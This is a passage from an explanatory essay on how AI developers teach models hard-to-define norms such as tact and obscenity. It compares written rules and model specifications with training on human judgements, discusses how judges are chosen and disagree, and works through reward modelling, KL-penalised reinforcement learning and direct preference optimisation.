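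The study was small, with 95 participants, and the result for r/Coronavirus is based on a single batch of ten comments. The published rules were also probably not the best possible. On the other hand, the Reddit participants regularly visited the communities, so those with the rules could draw on their own sense of what the moderators would allow, and probably did better than strangers would have.

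Cases have a weakness too, because the learner has to know which similarities between them matter. Caputo recalls Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from this alone which part of his father's behaviour to copy. Caputo also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that any two cases are alike, and different, in infinitely many ways.

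Researchers at the University of Washington have tried to show which similarities between cases matter. As Caputo describes their method, they took real requests for legal advice and asked legal experts which facts would change the right answer, such as whether the user was a minor. A language model then wrote new versions of each request that varied those facts, and members of the public judged possible replies. If the verdict changes between two versions that differ only in the user's age, a learner has good reason to think that age matters.

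Caputo doubts that this would be enough. Experts choose which facts to vary, so the set cannot show whether the public also cares about a fact they never considered. Without such guidance, a model might need cases covering almost every possible situation, which nobody could collect. The researchers had not yet trained a model on their cases when he wrote.

### Rules compared with training on many judgements

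A developer can also train a model on a large number of verdicts, so that it needs neither a rule nor a set of precedents to judge a new case. Companies that run online services have long used classifiers trained this way to find harmful content. People label thousands of examples under a written policy, and the classifier learns from the labels which content breaks it, without ever receiving the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that instead take the written policy together with a piece of content, and return a verdict with their reasoning.

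In *Performance and baseline evaluations*, its 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy. OpenAI published no figures for this comparison.

The people who labelled the examples were working from a written policy, yet a classifier trained only on their verdicts did better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the policy itself. If this finding holds, the verdicts may have reflected something that the labellers understood but the policy's wording did not convey. But the classifier might also have picked up the labellers' habits, or gpt-oss-safeguard might not be very good at applying policies.

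There is some evidence for the last explanation. In one test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46.3 per cent of the test items, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from and 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. These figures are low partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong, but they show that models given the same written policies reach quite different verdicts.

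Safety Reasoner was the most accurate at applying written rules in this test, but it had also learned from judged cases. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts who had applied a policy.

The company recommends a written policy when harms change quickly, when samples are too few to train a good classifier, and when an explanation matters more than speed. Its advice on subtle norms is mixed. It recommends a written policy for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly, but says a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks, so a developer with a norm such as tact would have to try both.

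### Written rules under strain

AI companies also write much longer rules for their models, called model specifications, which describe how a model should behave and why. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that these documents fail to settle. The project grew out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

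The researchers took pairs of worthwhile aims from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests where no reply could fully serve both. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift gadgets, with no moral lesson. They gave twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 such requests and scored how far each reply favoured each aim on a scale from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

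Zhang and colleagues then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they described as the only detailed specification available to the public. Three models judged whether each reply complied, did not comply or was ambiguous, and the majority verdict counted. Each judge had the complete document, and one was also among the five models being checked. All five models failed the check on 0.7 per cent of requests where their replies had been similar, and on 9.7 per cent where their replies had differed most. The researchers concluded that many of these requests had no compliant answer because the principles conflicted. For example, models were supposed to assume that users mean well, but also to restrict dangerous information that a well-meaning user might want.

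The judges also disagreed with one another, which matters more for testing a rule. Each pair agreed on about 70 per cent of replies, but kappa, in a version designed for three or more judges, was only 0.42. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on nearly half the replies by chance. In a blog post about the study, the researchers describe two judges who had both read the Model Spec but disagreed about a reply that questioned what the user had asked for. One approved, because the Spec says a model should behave like a conscientious employee, who may push back. The other objected that the user had only wanted some text transformed, and could also cite part of the Spec in support.

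This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.45 in the invented example, because it measures how well rule-followers agree with each other rather than with a panel, and no human panel judged the replies. The researchers also looked for difficult requests, so the Model Spec probably works much better on ordinary ones. They add that models may differ for reasons unrelated to the document, such as their earlier training.

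A specification can leave the difficult judgement to its reader, as OpenAI's rules on sexual writing do. In 2025 the Model Spec told models not to produce erotica, except in contexts such as science, news or creative work where sensitive content is appropriate. This is easy to apply only for someone who already knows when an explicit scene is appropriate in a novel. The word "appropriate" doesn't help anyone else, just as "serious value" is little help to a visitor trying to apply *Miller*.

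In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that Altman, the chief executive, defended the decision against critics. According to TechSpot, he also said that the new mode would produce "erotica" for verified adults but would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. Potter Stewart drew a similar line between hard-core pornography and everything else, and he too relied on people recognising the line without a definition.

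OpenAI has not yet had to apply this distinction in public. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, after two delays. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and that there was no launch date. The difficulty of defining erotica is not among these reasons, so the delay is not evidence that the distinction is unworkable.

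A rule can also be clear yet allow something almost everyone rejects. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on chatbot behaviour had permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Readers did not need a definition to see that this was wrong, and Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. People applying that rule might have agreed almost perfectly. Testing the wording for vagueness would not have exposed the problem, but a panel shown a few sample conversations would probably have rejected them immediately.

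### Notice, consistency and appeal

Rules have advantages that agreement with a panel does not measure. One is that people can learn in advance what is prohibited. A novelist who uses a writing tool can read a rule against depicting certain acts and plan her book accordingly. If the tool relies on a model trained on verdicts, she learns what it will refuse only when it refuses a request. Caputo similarly argues that the public can debate a list of principles more easily than thousands of choices made by anonymous workers.

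A written principle gives people less useful notice of how a model will behave when the principle is vague. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with one general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved rather well and was better at detecting harmfulness than a model trained on human preferences. But the researchers acknowledged that they had left the model to interpret the phrase. Reading the principle would not let anyone predict what the model would do in an unfamiliar case.

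Written rules can also make decisions more consistent. Human reviewers get tired and understand the same word in different ways, and Caputo suggests that a single model applying a set of principles would be more predictable. Zhang and colleagues' three judges disagreed, but they were three different models, so this is compatible with Caputo's suggestion. It does mean that the consistency would come from using one model throughout, and a company that replaced the model might change how the rule works without changing its wording. Caputo also notes that when people read a principle differently, their disagreement may draw attention to borderline cases that would go unnoticed if a single model decided them.

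Perhaps the best reason to keep a rule that fits imperfectly is that people can appeal decisions made under it. Suppose the novelist's tool rejects a chapter. Under a written rule, she can point out that the chapter contains none of the listed acts, and someone can check. Under a system of precedents, she can argue that her chapter differs from the cases used against it. Chen and Zhang count this kind of checking among the benefits of recording which precedents a decision relied on. If the verdict came from training alone, she can only ask a person to look again. The model might give her a reason, but that may not be what produced the verdict.

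Rules are also easier to change. OpenAI says it can revise the policies Safety Reasoner applies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When the standard changes, a model that learned a norm from examples usually needs new examples that someone has judged.

### When to combine rules and judgements

If the rule-followers match the first panel's verdicts nearly as closely as the second panel does, the developer should use the rule and skip training. Training alone may be enough if the gap is large, the disagreements appear scattered over all kinds of passages, and nobody will need individual verdicts explained. Many norms fall between these cases and will be better served by a mixture of a rule and training.

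Combining a written rule with trained judgement works well when one part of a norm is easy to state. A publisher might have an explicit rule that forbids any sexual content involving minors, regardless of artistic merit, and train a model on judgements to decide whether scenes between adults are gratuitous. The rule about minors should then hold however many tasteful examples the model sees.

A written rule can also be useful when it fails mainly on one kind of case. If 18 of the 24 disputed passages in the invented example were satire, the developer could keep the rule for everything else and add decided cases about satire. This would cost less than collecting thousands of verdicts on passages the rule already handles, and readers could still learn from the rule what to expect in most situations.

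Caputo proposes a method for norms in which the public should have a say. People would first choose principles, such as fairness. A language model would then write situations to which the principles might apply, and people's judgments of these cases would give the principles more definite meanings. People who chose different principles might still reach the same verdict, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and a model could treat such verdicts as fixed points. Caputo notes that the proposal still needs experiments.

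Combining methods can also save time and compute. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast trained classifiers over the content, then passes what they flag to Safety Reasoner, which is slower and makes the final decision by applying the written policy. A developer with a norm of taste might reverse the order, using a rule to decide the obvious cases and a model trained on judgements for the rest.

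A developer who combines a written rule with a trained model must decide which prevails when they conflict. Suppose a passage breaks no written rule but the model classifies it as a violation. If the model's classification stands, authors can no longer rely on the rule to know in advance what will be rejected. If the rule prevails, some passages that the panel would reject on sight will get through. The developer can send these conflicting cases to the panel and may be able to use its verdicts to improve the rule, but this is practical only if there are few of them.

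## Collecting the judgements that stand for the norm

If written rules don't fully capture a norm, the model has to learn the rest from people's judgements. A developer who collects them must choose the judges, the question, the instructions and the cases, and each choice affects what the model learns.

### Who should judge

Under *Miller*, jurors must apply the standards of the average person in their community, not their own. A developer can likewise ask judges whether a passage would offend most people in their community, or ask whether it offends the judges themselves. A judge who is hard to shock may say it would offend her neighbours but doesn't offend her. Asking about the community suits a small panel, though judges can be wrong about what their neighbours think. With a large sample of the community, the developer can ask for each judge's own reaction and avoid this guesswork.

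Experts and ordinary people often disagree. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In-house safety experts and a large panel of Americans rated every conversation. The expert label differed from the panel's majority verdict on 34 per cent of the conversations. On 30 per cent, the expert saw something unsafe and the majority did not, and on 4 per cent it was the reverse. These experts wrote guidelines for raters, so they may have had company policy in mind more than the panel did.

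Experts are sometimes less strict than amateurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed language, cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups were trained. An expert's judgement deserves extra weight when she is better at detecting a fact, such as the sex of a chick. But an expert can only report a community's standard and has no authority to overrule it.

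The people a remark targets may also judge it differently from everyone else. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated remarks about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated remarks about Asian people as less toxic. If the targeted groups should set the standard, a model trained on outsiders' ratings would be too strict about some remarks and too lax about others.

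A developer who wants the standard of a whole country can sample its population. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that the researchers who built POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings, recruited 262 people by quota to resemble the US population. But developers have usually used whoever was available. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that almost all those on large language models had used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In at least 13 papers, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing examples or evaluating the results.

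### What to ask each judge

A yes-or-no verdict shows whether a case breaches the norm, but not how serious the breach is. It also forces a judge who is in doubt to pick a side, unless she can answer "unsure", as the DICES raters could. About 6 per cent of their overall ratings were "unsure".

A rating from 1 to 5 records how bad a breach is, but people use scales differently, so one judge's 2 may be another's 4. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity model that predicted individual ratings far better once its developers added or subtracted a fixed amount for each rater, to allow for people who generally rate high or low.

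Comparisons avoid this problem. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep ratings as supplementary information. But both outputs may be bad, and Kirk and colleagues found that most studies gave judges no way to say so. This may be a particular problem when the subject is harm. A developer could fix it with little extra work by asking, after each comparison, whether the better output is acceptable.

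Comparisons can also lose the strength of a preference. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let people judging an early Anthropic chat assistant show how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers then discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Kirk and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2018 that found numerical ratings more useful than comparisons, though with earlier kinds of model.

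A judge can also rewrite an output until it satisfies her. If her only change to a letter of condolence is to delete "at least" from "at least he didn't suffer", the two versions show exactly what she objected to. But rewriting is slow, and many good judges can't do it. Bai and colleagues let some workers edit replies and assumed that each edited version was better than the original. These edits made up less than 10 per cent of the data from that stage of the project.

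### How much to tell the judges

Bai and colleagues wanted their assistant to be "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret these words "as they see fit". They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, which is close to the definition of a recognition-based norm.

A worker wrote a message, read two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it. In the helpfulness conversations, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply.

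The researchers did tell the workers in writing that lying isn't helpful, and that the assistant should be polite and never condone obviously illegal behaviour. On one page of this guidance, they assessed possible replies to a person introducing a new dog to the family cat, and marked down one that praised the expertise of "my son Cody" because an AI has no son. They also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers in Slack messages. So the workers used their own sense of what was helpful within limits the researchers had set.

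This approach let the researchers collect a large and varied set of judgements without much checking. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that the company had written earlier, a reward model trained on the workers' choices picked the better answer 86 per cent of the time. Another research group had reported an average human score of 75 per cent. The workers' choices evidently reflected much of what the researchers meant by those words.

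The researchers and the workers agreed on only about 63 per cent of the comparisons they both judged. With two replies to choose from, chance alone would produce agreement on about half, so kappa is about 0.26. Many of these pairs may have been close calls. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the two groups disagreed about close calls or about what "helpful" means.

The researchers found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data. They chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. The assistant therefore learned largely what a small group of fluent writers found helpful.

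Later in 2022, Anthropic relied less on workers' sense of harm. In the method described in *Constitutional AI*, people still compared replies for helpfulness, but a model judged harmlessness by applying written principles.

Developers now tend to give much longer instructions. Lambert describes companies that buy judgements from specialist vendors and agree with them on "intricate documents with extensive details, corner cases, and priorities". They spend the first weeks of a typical six-week contract calibrating the work, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches. Outsiders can seldom read these documents. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of published instructions is the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a model from 2022. This makes it hard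 to know how much of a current model's behaviour comes from the judges' own sense rather than the instructions.

Detailed instructions probably make judges agree more, but they can also lead judges to apply the written rule instead of their own sense of the norm. The model would then learn the written rule, including the gaps that the panel was meant to fill. It is safer to explain the circumstances of each case than to explain the norm. Judges need to know who is speaking to whom and which facts to take as given, since people in the moral dumbfounding experiments seem to have added risks that the story excluded. The developer can also ask judges afterwards what they assumed.

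### Which cases to show

A model can learn from a set of comparisons only the differences that occur between the outputs being compared. Bai and colleagues discovered this with their harmlessness data. Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a really good response to a harmful request, and the assistant learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

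The researchers had hoped for an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". To learn this, the assistant would have needed comparisons in which a thoughtful answer beat a flat refusal. They planned to ask workers to choose the best reply in future. They had tried something similar before, but workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour and then reward good, and sometimes chose the wrong reply.

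Another gap in their reward model was that all its training replies came from language models. The researchers wrote a polished but subtly false account of how American presidential elections work, and paired it with a reply that admitted ignorance. The reward model strongly preferred the false account. They suggest that it had never seen a reply like the false account during training.

Near-identical pairs help because two answers written separately usually differ in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in tact. To teach a model that a joke's teller matters, a developer can show it the same joke at the same funeral, told once by a guest and once by the widow. If judges accept the joke only from the widow, the wording can't explain the difference in their judgements.

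Pairs that a program makes are often less closely matched. Lambert describes a model writing two poems about a goldfish, only one of them under an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g. The poem that followed the instruction becomes the preferred answer. But the poems differ throughout, and Lambert remarks that the rejected one is also a worse poem. A model trained on this pair might learn to prefer better poems rather than to follow the instruction. Tne difference could be isolated by taking the preferred poem and changing the first word of one sentence so that it no longer starts with g.

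The developer also needs to collect borderline cases deliberately, since most ordinary text is nowhere near obscene and most bad jokes are plainly bad. Borderline cases are harder to learn from. As Bai and colleagues' assistant improved, workers had to choose between better replies, and the reward model's accuracy in predicting their choices fell from 74 per cent for the earliest assistant's replies to 70 per cent for an improved version's and 67 per cent for the latest version's. Borderline cases also need more judges, because a few people's verdicts are a poor guide to what the community thinks. The developer should still include plenty of ordinary cases, or the model will see borderline ones far more often than users produce them. The developer can search a finished dataset for the differences it contains, but by then the judges have already given their verdicts.

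### Why judges disagree

Judges may disagree because someone made a mistake, the case or question was vague, or they have different standards. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed often. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from noise caused by mistakes, badly designed tasks or poor examples.

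*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of posts that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The raters disagreed on 48.7 per cent of its 15,383 training posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 divided the raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper takes this as a sign that people set the threshold for hate speech at different points. That is plausible, because careless mistakes would probably be more scattered. But people who shared a threshold and were unsure what the two labels meant would also disagree mostly at that boundary.

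Asking judges again can help to separate the causes of disagreement. If a judge reverses her verdict when she sees the same case a week later, she was careless or undecided, or has since changed her criteria. If most judges agree once they know who is speaking to whom, the case was vague and the developer should rewrite it. If they still disagree when all the facts are settled, they probably have different standards, and the developer has to decide what to teach the model.

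### An example with five judges

Suppose five people judge two jokes. Three of them go to church regularly and two never do. Each joke offends three of the five.

| | Joke about a nun | Joke about an undertaker |
|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers who object | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Others who object | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Label by majority vote | offensive | offensive |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Churchgoers' own model learns | 1 | 0.67 |
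| Others' own model learns | 0 | 0.5 |

With a majority vote, the model learns that both jokes are offensive, just as it would if all five judges had objected. Majority labels can make a classifier look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite a test of toxicity classification in which performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the researchers accounted for dissenting labels. On that measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

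A soft label is the share of judges who chose a verdict, here 0.6. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to "offensive", a common training penalty is −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*). This penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at *p* = 0.99. Under the majority label the penalty is −ln *p*, which falls from 0.51 at *p* = 0.6 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. Training on soft labels therefore leads the model to reflect how much people disagree, instead of pushing it towards certainty as majority labels do. But both jokes have the same soft label, so the model can't learn from it that churchgoers and non-churchgoers differ much more over the nun joke than over the undertaker joke.

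A label from five people is a rough estimate of a community's judgement. If 60 per cent of a large community would call a joke offensive, there is still about a 32 per cent chance that most of a random panel of five would not. For a panel of 104, as in DICES, the chance is below 3 per cent.

Training a separate model for each group preserves the disagreement about the nun. But each model learns from fewer verdicts, and the developer has to choose the groups and decide which model to use for each reader.

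Real groups seldom divide as neatly as these churchgoers. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of offensiveness in DICES, POPQUORN and a third dataset, D3CODE, and found that most of the disagreement was between individuals, whatever their group. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people rated the same text, and in DICES the highest figure was 1.7 per cent. Two raters agreed 63 to 71 per cent of the time overall, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

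Group differences still mattered for averages. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict ratings with and without information about the rater. When a model had this information and reasoned about it, its accuracy on individual ratings fell from 58.3 to 56.5 per cent, but its squared error in estimating the average view of all raters also fell, from 0.120 to 0.075. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, which makes small group differences easier to detect.

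Combinations of traits may matter more than single ones. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports no clear effect of race or gender alone on safety ratings, but women reported more risks than men among white raters and fewer than men among raters classed as Asian. Researchers have also begun to record less obvious facts about judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of datasets, lists some that record judges' personality, current mood or past experience of toxic comments.

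### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues model each judge separately and leave the choice of panel until later. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time.

The model works rather like a film recommendation service. It predicts how a particular rater would rate a comment she has never seen, using the comment's text and what it has learned about her and the groups she belongs to. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of the 100 averages as its verdict. It also shows how often a different jury with the same make-up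 would have reached a different verdict.

An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. A version given only each rater's groups missed by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. These results, like those of Wang and colleagues, suggest that individual differences matter more than group membership. The full model also narrowed a gap between groups. The ordinary classifier's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full model.

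The researchers asked moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. Their share of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original data, and most moderators gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had already divided raters. The choice of jury clearly affects the outcome, though the experiment can't show that the new decisions were better.

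Unlike real jurors, the members of these juries never discuss a case. The program predicts each member's vote, typically from no more than a few dozen of that person's earlier ratings. Whoever picks the jury can also exclude people whose views are inconvenient. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it.

### Does averaging produce a norm that nobody holds?

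If three judges rate a joke 4 for offensiveness and two rate it 0, the average is 2.4. A model trained on that number learns that the joke is moderately offensive, which none of the judges believes. Gordon and colleagues describe an ordinary classifier's single output as coming from an "aggregated pseudo-human".

Combining comparisons by majority vote can produce inconsistent preferences even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three letters A, B, C from most to least tactful, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward model could give the letters scores that reproduce all three results.

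One reply is that a public standard doesn't have to be anyone's private standard. The average person in *Miller* is also hypothetical. Learned Hand thought of obscenity as a compromise, and people can accept a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. When people disagree about whether a website should remove a joke, the website has to overrule some of them whatever it does.

This reply works well for norms that strangers need in order to share a place or a website, but much less well for style and taste. If one editor likes long, ornate sentences and another likes short, plain ones, a model trained on both may write prose that neither would publish. The publisher would do better to choose one editor, or a few who agree. Similarly, a company that serves both Maine and Las Vegas may not need a compromise if it can use a different standard in each place.

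In any of these cases the developer should keep each judge's verdicts separate, along with whatever the judge agrees to reveal about herself. If the developer keeps only an average, nobody can recover the individual verdicts from it. Keeping them creates a privacy risk, though, because a detailed record of a judge's opinions and background could identify her even without her name.

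## Training the model on the judgements

A developer can train a model on the panel's judgements in three common ways. The model can imitate demonstrations, learn to write what a reward model scores highly, or learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Many developers begin with demonstrations and then refine the model with comparisons.

### Imitating demonstrations

Suppose someone has written a good answer to the woman who asks whether she looks tired. A program gives the model her question and the first few words of the answer, and records the probability *p* that the model assigns to the next word of the answer. The penalty for that word is −ln *p*, which is 3.0 if the probability is 5 per cent and 0.7 if it is 50 per cent. The program adds up the penalties for the whole answer and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the total. After training on a few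 thousand such answers, the model is much more likely to write similar ones.

This calculation gives every word equal weight. If someone adds "at least" to a letter of condolence, nearly all the other words stay the same, so the total penalty hardly changes. The model may learn the greeting, length and gentle rhythm of good letters long before it learns to leave out those two words.

When the demonstration is a verdict, such as "obscene" after the description of a film, training penalises the model only for its judgement. Imitation is therefore better suited to teaching a model to judge than to teaching it to write tactfully.

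### Learning a score from comparisons

The use of comparisons in modern AI owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A programmer normally writes a formula for the reward. The researchers wanted to train programs on tasks where people could "only recognize the desired behavior" and might be unable to demonstrate it.

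One of these tasks was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The robot learned from these choices rather than from a written formula for rewarding backflips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again.

The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a wider panel would have approved of the result. Few people would argue about what counts as a backflip, though, whereas judges of tact often disagree. On eight standard robotics tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons, mostly made by contractors, nearly matched programs trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

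The same method works for text. Nobody tells the reward model what score to give each reply. It learns the scores from thousands of judges' choices, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance that a judge prefers A. If A scores 1.1 higher, e^−1.1 is about 0.33, and the chance is 1 / 1.33, or 75 per cent. A gap of 2.2 raises the chance to 90 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

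For each recorded choice, the penalty is −ln of the probability the reward model gave that choice. If the model scores A 1.1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.29 if the judge chose A and 1.39 if the judge chose B. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The backflip researchers counted a tie as half a vote each way. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

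A prediction of 75 per cent could mean that three judges in four firmly prefer A or that every judge leans slightly towards it, and the score is the same either way. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions. This means no particular score marks the line between tactful and tactless.

### Raising the score without leaving the original model

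The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the model could drift towards strange text that scores well only because no judge ever saw anything like it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training tries to maximise

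average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here *y* is a reply, π₀(*y*) is its probability under the original model, and π(*y*) is its probability under the new one. Both averages are taken over the new model's replies. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty for differing from the original model.

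The best possible model for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The optimal model, π*, gives each reply its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by *Z*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other model does better, because the objective for any model π equals β ln *Z* minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same.

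Suppose the original model has two replies to a request for a joke, a crude one that it gives 20 per cent of the time and a clean one that it gives 80 per cent of the time. The clean reply scores 1.1 higher, and β is 0.5. The clean reply's probability is multiplied by exp(1.1 / 0.5) = exp(2.2), or about 9.03, relative to the crude one's:

- Crude: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- Clean: 0.80 × 9.03 = 7.22
- Crude reply's new share: 0.20 / (0.20 + 7.22) ≈ 0.027

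The frequency of the crude reply falls from 20 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. Removing it entirely would increase the reward slightly but increase the penalty by more. The objective is 0.88 for the original model, 1.002 for the best one and 0.988 for a model that never gives the crude reply.

| β | How often the best model gives the crude reply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% |
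| 0.1 | 0.0004% |

The judges were the same in every row, so how strictly a model follows a norm depends partly on β, which the developer chooses and the panel never sees. If the original model had been equally likely to give either reply, a β of 1 would reproduce the panel's own split, with 25 per cent of replies being crude. A β of 0.5 would cut that to 10 per cent, giving the minority who liked the crude joke less influence on the model than their share of the choices would suggest.

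Under this formula, a reply whose probability starts above zero never reaches zero, whatever the value of β. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on this training alone to enforce a prohibition that allows no exceptions, such as a ban on sexual content involving minors.

In practice nobody can calculate *Z*, because it would mean adding up a term for every reply the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error and may stop well short of it.

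### Verdicts as rewards

The reward can also come from a classifier that labels one sentence at a time, rather than from comparisons, as in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020). Earlier research had trained that paper's classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The comic supplied labelled examples of good behaviour without defining it.

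The researchers had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continue sentences from three collections of stories. The classifier labelled each continuation as normative, meaning in keeping with society's norms, or non-normative, and training penalised the model for the non-normative ones. Paid workers then judged continuations the model wrote before and after this training.

| Source of the opening sentences | Non-normative before | Non-normative after |
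|---|---|---|
| Stories of everyday life | 58% | 23% |
| Plots of popular fiction | 73% | 53% |
| Summaries of science fiction | 27% | 18% |

The falls range from 27 to 61 per cent, though the first two rows are based on only about 50 sentences for each model. The classifier agreed with the workers on 81 to 91 per cent of sentences, depending on the collection. The comic was a poor guide for the everyday stories, so the researchers had to collect new labels.

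On science fiction, the classifier recorded a fall of more than half, from 35 to 16 per cent, but the human judges saw a fall of less than a third. The classifier also judged the behaviour that a sentence described, so the training discouraged the model from depicting villains as well as bad manners, even though a story about a murder is not itself indecent. Peng and colleagues recognise that many stories need characters who break the rules. A novelist might therefore find the fine-tuned model less useful.

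### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published a way to train on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. They called it direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the solution above, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z

If a model is already the best one for some reward, the reward can be worked out from how far the model has raised or lowered each reply's probability. *Z* remains unknown, but it is the same for both replies to a request, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

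r_A − r_B = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

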